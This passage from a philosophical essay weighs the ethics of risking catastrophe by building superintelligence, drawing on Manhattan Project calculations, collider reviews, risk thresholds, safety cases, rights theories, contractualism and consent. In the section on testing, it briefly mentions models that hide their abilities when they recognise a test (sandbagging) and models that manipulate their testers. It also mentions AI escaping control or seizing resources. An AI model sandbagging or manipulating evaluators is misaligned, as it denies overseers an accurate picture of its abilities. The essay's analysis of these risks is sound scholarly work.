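The sum is right only if the releases are independent, which here means that the next model is just as dangerous as the last even after all the earlier ones have turned out well. The true risk could be lower or higher. If the 2% reflects doubt about whether a company's training method works at all, and the harm from a bad method would show up at once, then a safe first release would show that the method works, and 35 releases would be hardly riskier than one. But a flaw might stay hidden until a model was capable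 enough to do real damage. Dozens of harmless releases would then be weak evidence of safety, and the risk would grow with each more powerful model. Counting releases is also a crude measure, since a minor update adds almost no danger and one large advance could add most of it.

A risk threshold for a single model therefore means little without a limit on the total risk from the whole series of models. Somebody would have to track that total across all developers, because the risks from OpenAI's and Google's models fall on the same people.

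### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of scientists calculating whether they were about to end the world. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might ignite the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made the air hot enough for fusion to produce energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there.

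Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked on the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski later did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos, and Bethe considered the question closed well before the Trinity test of July 1945. All the people who assessed the danger were building the bomb, and they worked in secret.

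Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a report of August 1946. Where they lacked data, they deliberately assumed whatever made the danger look greatest. They still found that the hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and just above a hundred billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such a temperature, according to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The physicists left open a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and ended by calling for further work.

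Häggström describes the project going ahead despite that call, but the report came thirteen months after the test, so nobody in July 1945 could have ignored any doubts its closing lines express. The physicists relied on earlier calculations, and those best placed to judge them, such as Bethe, had no doubts.

Compton's threshold is much harder to document. It comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with him. According to Nautilus, Buck reported that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. In Horgan's version, Compton approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million. That figure is about a ninth of the first, and it is an estimate rather than a limit. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been a probability: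 "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Nautilus also questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, he accepted about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. Buck also has him say that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. Taken literally, that statement rules out even a three-in-a-million risk.

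Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to make a similar calculation. He and three of his students propose a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark puts the danger at 90%, according to the Guardian report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it escaping human control*. Asking a company to publish its estimate is reasonable, because the company would at least have to defend a number. But Bethe and Konopinski could compare two rates that followed from known physics, and their answer held even under pessimistic assumptions. Nobody has comparable equations for a superintelligence, so a Compton constant would be as disputed as p(doom) already is.

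### Particle colliders

Physicists later had to answer the same kind of question in public. In 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its new heavy-ion collider, some people feared that it might create a black hole, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory asked four physicists to review these fears. They based much of their reassurance on the fact that the Moon has survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays with energies like those in the collider.

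The argument from cosmic rays was incomplete, because what they produce flies off at great speed, whereas something made in a collider's head-on collision might come to rest inside the Earth. When CERN, the European physics laboratory, was preparing its Large Hadron Collider, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this problem for black holes by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole and have survived. Evidence from elsewhere in space is also better than the Earth's survival, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it.

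In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected to how his colleagues had decided that the risk from the colliders was small enough, though he did not claim that the colliders were dangerous. One group had offered an upper bound of two in 100 million as reassurance. With six billion people alive at the time, that bound was compatible with 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious bound in the Brookhaven review was compatible with 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent calculated that matching ordinary policy on radiation would require a risk of catastrophe no higher than about 10<sup>-15</sup> a year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

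Cosmic rays alone could provide only an upper bound on the risk, and the physicists had theoretical reasons to think that the true risk was far lower. Kent's limit also relies on the kind of multiplication that Häggström distrusts. Neither objection undermines Kent's advice on procedure. He wanted people to agree on an acceptable bound before anyone proposed an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. Otherwise the people who want to run the experiment calculate the risk first and then judge it acceptable.

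### When the reassuring argument is wrong

Kent questioned what counts as a small risk. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg asked how anyone could know that a risk was so small. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), they point out that when an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion, this is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of catastrophe is

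P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to the total risk. This is ten thousand times the calculated figure, so reducing that figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

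Experts at this level do make serious mistakes. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not contribute to the explosion. Checking their arithmetic would not have revealed this mistake, which is why Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distinguish errors in calculation from errors in the model and in the underlying theory.

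A second argument can help if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Two independent arguments, each with a 0.1% chance of being flawed, would both be flawed only once in a million cases. But independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them all. Two safety arguments from people with the same training and employer may likewise share a flaw.

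The formula doesn't rule out everyday activities just because the arguments for their safety might be flawed, since it also counts how much risk remains if an argument fails. An argument that boiling a kettle won't end the world might be flawed, but people have boiled billions of kettles without incident, so the risk would be negligible even with no theory of kettles. For a new kind of collider, the remaining risk is harder to estimate, and for superintelligence, many of the people building it would put it at 10% or more. An argument that a particular superintelligence was safe would therefore need a far smaller chance of error than an argument about a collider to bring the total risk equally low.

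### Precaution and the burden of proof

Thresholds are of little use when people can't agree on a probability. The precautionary principle is meant to guide decisions in such cases. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Governments may still weigh the costs of those measures. Scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further. They wanted precautions whenever an activity threatened health or the environment, with the burden of proof on its proponents.

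Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle to extinction from AI. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, through the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI, though they grant that its exact legal content is disputed. Even if they are right, a duty to act under uncertainty leaves largely open how strict the action must be. A government could claim to meet the Rio Declaration's version of the principle with reporting rules that put no limits on what developers build.

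The stronger version has the opposite problem. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it forbids every option, including inaction, since inaction also has dangers. In Aaronson's nuclear example, precautions against reactors led to more coal smoke. Similarly, a strict rule against threats to health would forbid building superintelligence, but it would also forbid leaving people to die of diseases that superintelligence might cure.

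Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, tried to rescue the principle in 2006 by limiting where it applies. He argued that we should choose the option with the least bad worst case when we have no reliable probabilities, some options have outcomes we could not accept, and we care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The threat must also be realistic. This last condition is important because people will invoke precaution on very slight grounds. For example, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz 2026) derives a duty of caution about artificial general intelligence partly from the fact that horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years without being clever, while humans have endangered themselves within 300,000.

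Superintelligence clearly meets the condition about probabilities, and extinction is as unacceptable as an outcome can be. But it may not meet the condition about gains. A healthy young person who likes the world as it is may care little about living for centuries, but Bostrom's heart patient cares a great deal about surviving. Gardiner's version therefore favours caution more clearly for some of the people at risk than for others, and it can't settle the matter without the argument about benefits.

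A developer can't dismiss the danger from AI merely because nobody has proved it. Scientists normally expect proof from whoever claims that an effect exists, because they would rather miss a real effect for a while than accept a false one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that practical decisions can call for the reverse. If an aircraft engine may have a serious defect, it is better to delay the flight and find nothing wrong than to take off with a defective engine.

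Häggström wants developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system, and says they have utterly failed to do so. When people ask who gave AI companies the right, Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electricity or the car. Nobody did, and most of us are glad they went ahead. But people could learn from the harm those inventions caused, which would be impossible after an extinction. For example, engineers tested airbags on dummies of many sizes before the bags went into millions of cars around 1990. The bags still injured people, so the engineers studied the accidents and improved the design.

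Nobody can prove that a technology is perfectly safe, so demanding such proof would amount to a ban. Developers can meet the burden of proof only if someone tells them how safe their systems must be and what evidence would show it.

### What other industries promise

In civil aviation, a failure that would bring down an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which American and European regulators take to mean a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners used to have a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused roughly a tenth of them. To keep new designs from doing worse, the regulators allowed one accident from system failures per ten million hours and divided that allowance among about a hundred possible failures. A series of AI releases would need a similar limit on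 total risk, divided among the releases.

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity. It can tolerate a higher risk of core damage because a damaged core usually stays inside its containment building. Britain's safety regulator sets a limit on the risk to each person. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the benefit of society, it regards a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable. Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly over the decade, comes to about 1% a year for every person on Earth, a hundred times that limit.

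AI developers have promised to set thresholds, but not numbers like these. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below that point. The thresholds they have published mostly describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It did not specify how low the probability of such harm had to be.

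Companies have a good reason not to give a number. A company can test whether a model can explain how to make a virus, but it can't measure the chance of a global catastrophe, and a made-up figure would look more scientific than it was. Without a number, though, nobody outside the company can tell whether "sufficiently" means one in a million or Aaronson's 2%.

The tests themselves have weaknesses. Häggström points out that no finite number of them can cover every situation a model will meet once the public has it, and that users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model that recognises a test may also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed sandbagging among the abilities for which the company had yet to develop tests. Testing a model also requires running it, so if it is dangerously good at manipulating people,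 the testers will be the first people exposed to that danger.

Other industries combine the threshold and the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case, and the regulator judges it. The platform may not operate until the regulator has accepted the case, so the burden of proof lies with the operator, as Häggström wants for AI.

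*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sets out the arguments a developer of advanced AI might make that its system is safe. The easiest to defend is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. Once a model is able to, the developer can argue that its controls would stop the model even if it tried, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one. The evidence is weakest for claims about trust, which a developer would need most for a superintelligence.

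A good safety record can't make up for this. After *n* releases without a catastrophe, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that the risk per release is below about 3/*n*. After a hundred safe releases, the risk could still be about 3% per release. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about three million safe releases, even if every model were equally dangerous. A developer who claims a much lower risk than the record supports has to rely on argument, which may be flawed. If a safety case for a superintelligence had a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk of catastrophe were 10% if it was wrong, the total risk would be at least 0.5%, however small a risk the developer had calculated.

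## When it is permissible to put others at risk

Even if everyone agreed that a system carried a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, its developer would not necessarily be permitted to expose other people to that risk. Yet people put one another in danger all the time without asking. A driver could kill a pedestrian, and someone making toast could start a fire that spreads to the flat next door. If everyone had a strict right not to be put at risk, nobody would be allowed to drive or make toast. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

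Giving up the right altogether has consequences at least as strange. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. If people have only a right not to be harmed, the man has wronged nobody. But surely a bystander could use force to stop him, a court could punish him, and no amount of enjoyment would excuse him.

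Perhaps the risk itself was a harm to the stranger. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein thinks so, and Stephen Perry disagrees. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) explains Perry's reasoning with the example of a toxin that gives a quarter of factory workers a lung disease. Each worker either has the constitution that makes the toxin dangerous or lacks it. The 25% figure reflects our ignorance about who has it, and adds nothing to what happens to any of them. Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can violate a right. Calling risks harms would not remove the puzzle anyway, because we would still have to say why the toast-maker may inflict this harm and the roulette player may not.

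Robert Nozick, who posed the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought it arbitrary to solve it by forbidding only risks above some threshold. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he notes that we hold that stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, so we don't normally excuse a violation for being small. Smith adds a practical difficulty. Suppose the roulette player picks his gun at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. With enough revolvers, the risk falls below that of making toast, but he still isn't permitted to pull the trigger.

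Thresholds also fail when a risk falls on many people. Suppose a man can dump a chemical in a pond, with a one in 1,000 chance of harming his neighbour, or in a river, with a one in a million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. A threshold of one in 10,000 per person would forbid him to use the pond but allow him to use the river. Yet if the risks are independent, dumping the chemical in the river has a 63% chance of harming somebody.

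### Paying for the risk

Nozick considered letting people put others at risk if they paid for it. They might pay only those they actually harmed, which is roughly how motor insurance works. This rule permits driving, but it deals badly with Russian roulette played on someone else, because the player owes nothing if the chamber is empty and can't compensate the victim if the shot kills him.

Alternatively, they might pay everyone they put at risk. A driver would then owe a tiny sum to each person in town, and finding them all would cost more than the journey was worth. The rule also seems to allow roulette if the player leaves enough money for the person he endangers. Nozick did not think payment could justify everything. If people could do anything to us as long as they paid afterwards, we would live in fear. Someone who takes first and pays later also keeps all the profit, which he would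 have to share if he needed our agreement.

Nozick suggested that the cases also differ because roulette has no value for society and is not a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith doubts that this explains the moral difference, since making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and roulette would be no better if it were a cherished village tradition.

### A right against every risk

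McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that we have a right against every risk, however small, but denies that this right would forbid almost everything we do. He borrows two ideas from Judith Jarvis Thomson, although she rejected the right itself. The first is that rights are not absolute. If I suddenly need a drug to save my life, and you have plenty but are away on holiday, I may take some. I infringe your property right and owe you compensation, but I do nothing wrong. The second is that infringing a right is permissible if it does enough good to outweigh the burden on the person who holds the right.

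McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. The burden of a Sunday drive is small enough that the driver's pleasure can justify it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation against their will imposes such a large burden that, in normal circumstances, no amount of good would justify it.

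A Sunday drive may give a man who lives by the road a one in a million chance of death, the same chance he would face if someone played Russian roulette on him with a million-chambered revolver. The difficulty for McCarthy's rule is that it treats the two acts alike if they give the same pleasure. McCarthy replies that the roulette player intends to impose a risk, while the driver only foresees it.

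Smith changes the intentions to test whether they explain why people may use a toaster but may not play low-risk roulette on a neighbour. Suppose a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him toast if he plays this roulette. He only wants toast, but he still may not play. Now suppose a spiteful man uses his toaster only because it slightly endangers his neighbour. His motive is nasty, but nobody may break his fingers to stop him. Intentions therefore can't explain most of the difference between playing roulette and using a toaster.

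It also seems odd that a wish for toast could override a right. McCarthy suspects that this seems odd only because we still half believe that rights are absolute. He also thinks people take tiny risks too lightly when those risks fall on very large numbers of others. But in *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder argues that the rights of the person acting count too. People have a right not to be exposed to serious risks without sufficient reason, but they also have a limited right to do things that endanger others, because forbidding all such things would leave nobody free. On this view, the toast-maker can appeal to that limited right as well as to his wish for toast.

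### Fair exchange

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden as part of a fair exchange. For example, you may endanger me by driving because I may do the same to you. The exchange can also involve different kinds of risks and benefits, so someone who never drives may still gain from ambulances and deliveries. Hansson requires the whole system to be fair and to work to the advantage of each person exposed to its risks.

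Hansson's principle permits driving and condemns ordinary Russian roulette. A rule that let us all play Russian roulette on one another would be reciprocal, but it would benefit nobody. A harder case is a television company that plays the game with a million-chambered revolver and spends the profits on hospitals that everyone uses. Everybody might be safer on balance, yet the game still seems wrong. Hansson could reply that a fair system would fund the hospitals without the game. But then showing that everyone gains from a risky practice would not be enough to justify it, and we would also have to compare it with the alternatives.

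### Harm that would need explaining

Smith thinks the answer lies in a second meaning of "risk". If a neighbour died because someone made toast, we would want an explanation, perhaps that the wiring was faulty and everybody was asleep. We wouldn't need one if a sleeping stranger died in a game of Russian roulette, however many revolvers there were, because the bullet had to be somewhere. Nor do we need to explain why a particular set of lottery numbers came up, even though it was extremely improbable.

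Smith calls this second kind of risk "normic". It is high when the harm would be a normal result of the action, and low when the harm could occur only if something else went wrong. He proposes that we have a right not to be exposed to high normic risk. Playing roulette violates this right, but making toast does not. Careful driving usually doesn't either, since a fatal crash normally has some further cause, such as a burst tyre. Smith tentatively connects this with responsibility, because we blame people less for a death that also required a gas leak they didn't know about.

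Smith's account handles the toast and roulette cases better than the others do, but it handles the river case less well. Suppose a high fence keeps people away from the water, so anyone harmed must have climbed over it. The normic risk is then low, even if so many people live downstream that somebody will probably climb over and be poisoned. Smith accepts that dumping the chemical in the river could then be better than dumping it in the pond, where no fence protects the neighbour. Many people would disagree. He mentions that we could also recognise a right against high probabilities of harm, and cases like this suggest that we should.

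### Applying these answers to AI

Russian roulette with a ten-chambered revolver carries a 10% risk of death, about the figure that Hubinger and Hinton give for AI. A developer who accepts their estimate can't justify the risk by appealing to the problem of paralysis, the objection that forbidding all risk to others would forbid almost everything we do. A theory can permit making toast and driving without permitting risks anywhere near 10%. Unlike roulette, though, superintelligence could bring enormous benefits, so the comparison alone does not show that building it is wrong.

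Nobody can be compensated if everyone is dead, and people who had permanently lost control of their future could not force anyone to compensate them. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a principle that would forbid risking more damage than anyone could realistically repair, and extinction is the clearest example of such damage.

The remaining option is to pay people in advance. Suppose people would accept a one in 10,000 risk of death for $100. At the same rate, a 10% risk would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for eight billion people, which is several times what the world produces in a year. Even this is probably too low, since people tend to demand a higher rate as the danger grows. Few would accept certain death for $1 million, which is what the same rate implies.

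On McCarthy's theory, a 10% risk of death is as great a burden as a harm one tenth as bad as death, and here everyone would bear it. The benefits would have to outweigh that burden by a wide margin. Cures for most diseases might be enough. But McCarthy thinks some burdens, such as the high dose of radiation, are so great that normally no amount of good could justify them, and a 10% risk of death may be one of these. He also thinks that people who impose a risk should first ask those who would bear it, unless asking would be unduly difficult.

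The risk is also not reciprocal. OpenAI and Google may endanger each other's employees, but a farmer in Bolivia imposes no comparable danger on either company. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends sorting people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, because some combinations of these roles are ethically troubling. Most drivers have all three roles, and so do the founders of an AI company, who would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else but could gain great wealth and influence if things go well. The farmer bears the same danger and might benefit, but has no say in the decision.

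The founders are exposed to the risk themselves, so they aren't simply imposing it on others. But someone with more to gain can reasonably accept a higher risk, so the founders' willingness to take it is poor evidence that the farmer should. They could answer that new medicines would eventually reach him too, and Hansson's principle allows for such an exchange. But the farmer would have to be able to rely on the exchange, so somebody must be able to hold the companies to it.

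On Smith's account, the probability of a catastrophe matters less than how it would come about. If Häggström is right that almost any goal gives a powerful AI reason to seize resources, and nobody knows how to give it human goals, then a catastrophe would be a normal result of launching the system and need no special explanation, even if its probability were only 1%. Someone who expects such systems to be safe by default would say that a catastrophe could happen only if something unusual went wrong. A developer could make this more plausible by adding independent safeguards, all of which would have to fail for a catastrophe to happen. But if the probability were still 10%, a right against high probabilities of harm would forbid the launch.

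### Contractualism and the vaccines

Contractualists ask what we could justify to each person affected. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. People may object only on their own behalf, and we may not add their objections together. Suppose we can either save Ann's life or spare any number of other people a mild headache. We should save Ann, because nobody else has an objection nearly as strong as hers.

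What counts as a person's objection is less clear when nobody knows who will suffer. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) describes an example of this problem from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs for life. The second leaves each child with a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying from the virus.

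Ex ante contractualism judges the choice by each child's prospects before vaccination. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, supposes that full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine then gives each child an expected value of 8, and the second gives 9.99. Any parent who cared only about their own child would choose the second. Frick concludes that we can justify the second vaccine to each of the million children.

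Ex post contractualists judge a policy by what happens to people afterwards. With the second vaccine, we should expect about 1,000 children to die, and it is practically certain that at least one will. That child's objection is stronger than any child's objection to a paralysed leg, so on this view we should produce the first vaccine, even though it will paralyse a million legs. Most people find this hard to accept. The main objection to the ex post view is that the same reasoning counts against aviation and bridge-building, which also lead to some deaths.

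The main objection to the ex ante view is that it allows us to sacrifice people so long as we don't know who they are. For example, it could allow a rule under which doctors choose a few people by lot and perform painful, dangerous experiments on them against their will. Everyone might have better prospects under this rule, because medicine would advance and few people would be chosen. Frick replies that we must be able to justify each stage of a policy to each person at the time, and once someone has been chosen, the doctors cannot justify the experiments to that person.

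Rüger's reply is a case with only one stage. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes us choose whether he shoots at the one weak box, which will kill the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, which will slightly disfigure everyone in them. If we refuse to choose, he will kill all 26. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we should save her. If the boxes are opaque and disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, the expected value of each hostage's life is 9.62 if the villain shoots the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots the others. On the ex ante view, we should now let Zeta die, although the only change is that we can't see her.

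Each side has tried to repair its theory. Frick admits that ex ante contractualism sometimes needs help from other principles, such as a concern for the total number of lives lost. Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but lets people object to the risks they have lived under as well as to the harms they suffer. His theory can permit the second vaccine, depending on how much weight these objections get. This makes it flexible, but we need to know how much risk is acceptable before we can set the weight. The philosopher Steuwer doubts that the division between ex ante and ex post views is helpful, since a theory meant to guide us when we don't know the outcome can't simply be about outcomes.

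### When everyone lives or dies together

Frick assumes that each child's luck is independent of the others', but an AI that caused extinction would kill everyone at once. A 10% chance that all eight billion people die together gives each person the same prospects as a separate 10% risk for each of them, which would kill about 800 million. The two cases are therefore equivalent on the ex ante view. Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, argues that linked fates are a general problem for the view.

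The ex post view may do no better. Rüger suggests that its supporters can weight an objection by the chance that someone will end up with it. The objection then counts in full when the risks are separate, because some people are certain to die, but only a tenth as much when everyone shares one risk, because there is a 90% chance that nobody dies. On this version of the theory, the objection to losing 800 million people is stronger than the objection to a 10% chance of losing everyone. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, perhaps because of the people who would never be born, will have to appeal to something other than individual objections.

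### The young and the old

On the ex ante view, the important question is whether a launch would improve everyone's prospects. Suppose we measure prospects in expected years of life, as Bostrom does, and that a successful launch would add 20 years to every life while a failed one would kill everybody immediately. A person with *L* years left then gains on average if the risk of failure is below 20/(*L* + 20).

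| Years left without a launch | Highest risk at which the person gains | Expected years at a 30% risk | Expected years at a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 21 | 18 |
| 40 | 33% | 42 | 36 |
| 70 | 22% | 63 | 54 |

With a 40% risk, a person with 10 years left gains 8 years on average, while a person with 70 years left loses 16. The gamble benefits the old and harms the young, so it is not in everyone's interest, judged before the outcome is known. With a 30% risk, a person with 40 years left, which is about average, gains 2 years, but the person with 70 years left still loses 7. A developer could truthfully say that the launch would lengthen the average person's life, but that would not justify imposing the risk on a child.

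*Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp, 2015) turns the ex ante view into a rule for regulators, who should permit a risky activity only if it can be expected to leave nobody worse off. Otherwise, regulators can demand better safety or make the winners share their gains with the losers. In this illustration, safety measures would have to bring the risk below 22%. Sharing would be difficult, because at a 40% risk the young person would need about 47 extra years instead of 20, and the old have no years to give. They could give money, but it would be worthless to the young after a catastrophe.

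### If the gains are far larger

The conflict disappears if success brings enough extra life. With Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, a 40% risk gives both people 840 expected years, and both would still gain at a 90% risk. If these are the only options and years are all that matter, the ex ante view permits a launch that will probably kill everyone. Frick's test of each stage would not forbid it, because a single launch has no later stage at which someone picks out the victims. But the test would require a developer who planned a series of launches to justify each one again, using what people had learned about the danger by then.

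A supporter of the ex ante view who agrees with Häggström that years of life don't measure what people want could still refuse such a bet. Morgan-Knapp's rule would also forbid the launch if even one person could expect no extra years from it, since any risk would leave that person worse off.

If waiting makes the launch safer, the interests of the young and the old conflict again. Suppose that 15 years of research would cut the risk from 40% to 10%, and that success would still bring 1,400 years of life. Waiting would raise the young person's expected years from 840 to 1,275, a gain of 435. The old person would die before the launch and so lose 830 expected years. If we compare only prospects, the old person's objection to waiting is stronger than the young person's objection to launching now, so we should launch now.

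But the young person objects to being put in danger, while the old person objects to not being rescued. Every theory of rights in this debate begins from a right not to be endangered, and none gives a sick person a general right to a cure that can be obtained only by risking other people's lives. If this difference matters enough, the old person cannot insist on an immediate launch, but still has a strong claim to faster medical research that doesn't endanger everyone else.

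## What consent could mean for a risk to everyone

The young person and the old person would both have less to complain about if they had agreed to the launch. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation doesn't wrong a patient who understood the danger and chose the operation. But AI developers have not asked the people they may be endangering. Tristan Harris, a longtime critic of technology companies, complained in a podcast quoted by the Daily Maverick that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". He also said that the heads of the leading labs put the chance of humanity being wiped out at 20%. That oversimplifies their views, but his complaint about consent would still be serious if the chance were 5%, and would stop applying only if the risk were negligible.

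It is less clear what asking eight billion people would involve, or what would count as a yes.

### The rules in medicine

Doctors and medical researchers have the most developed rules about consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient's consent is valid if the patient has and understands the relevant information, decides voluntarily, and has the mental capacity to decide. Patients may also refuse treatment, even if their doctors think it foolish to do so. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, can refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life. One purpose of these rules is to protect people from researchers who would put science and their own careers ahead of their subjects. Another is to prevent anyone from having arbitrary control over someone else. The same restraints would be useful for AI developers.

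Most of the people whom superintelligence would endanger lack the information needed for consent. Many have surely never heard that some of its builders think it could kill them. A developer could inform them even without a reliable estimate of the risk, by telling them how widely the experts' guesses differ. Volunteers in an early drug trial can likewise give valid consent before anyone knows all the side effects, provided the researchers don't hide what they do know.

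It is harder to make sure that people understand what they have heard. Participants in medical trials tend to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risks, even after a careful explanation. Some experiences also change people's values so much that nobody can know beforehand what the experience would be like, and living for 1,400 years would surely be one. Some philosophers reply that consent can still be valid if people know how little they understand.

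It is also uncertain whether people could agree voluntarily. Coercion usually means threatening to make someone much worse off unless they agree, and developers are not doing that. Ethics committees also worry about offers so tempting that they cloud a person's judgement, and the offer of centuries of youth might do so. The more serious worry is that people may have no decent alternative. Yet we accept a heart patient's consent to surgery even though she has no decent alternative either. One explanation is that the surgeon did not take away her other options, whereas a robber who says "your money or your life" does take away his victim's.

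Suppose someone agrees to Anthropic building superintelligence only because they expect OpenAI to build it anyway. Anthropic could compare itself to a surgeon whose patient accepts a risky operation because of a danger the surgeon didn't create. But OpenAI could say the same about Anthropic. If the companies have together made it impossible to choose a world without the race, agreeing to one of them is more like handing a wallet to a robber.

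Superintelligence fails the remaining test. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it, but nobody can refuse the risk of extinction for themselves alone. Nor could anyone withdraw if humanity lost control of a superintelligence. Participants in a medical trial can leave at any time, and the encyclopedia suggests that people may be unable to sign away this right even if they want to.

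### A veto for everyone

Hansson, whose principle of fair exchange permits driving, thinks it is a mistake to extend informed consent from individual patients to large groups. If everyone in a group has the right to refuse, a single objector can stop a railway or a power station. Hansson thinks an arrangement that "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted by Häggström) should not be called informed consent.

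If each of the world's eight billion people had a veto, superintelligence would in effect be banned. Even if all but one person in a million agreed to it, 8,000 people would still refuse. Some might refuse only to demand payment for changing their minds. If the rule applied to every kind of risk, it would bring back the problem of paralysis, with people blocking one another in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk calls "a society of stalemates".

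Someone who fears superintelligence could answer that we need a veto only over projects that might kill everyone. Bridges and vaccines would be unaffected, so technological progress wouldn't stop. This narrower rule is much easier to defend, but it would still let one healthy person deny a possible cure to every heart patient in the world, even if the risk had fallen to one in a thousand and everyone else wanted to go ahead. Häggström has said that such a blanket prohibition might be too much even for him.

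Governments often put people at risk without asking each of them. A change to traffic rules may raise or lower the number of road deaths, but hardly anyone thinks every citizen must agree to it first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that public health works by looser rules than medicine. It also suggests that the need for full consent grows when an intervention is riskier, involves more controversial values, or is carried out by people with conflicts of interest and little supervision. On each of these counts, the need for full consent is greater for building superintelligence than for most medical operations.

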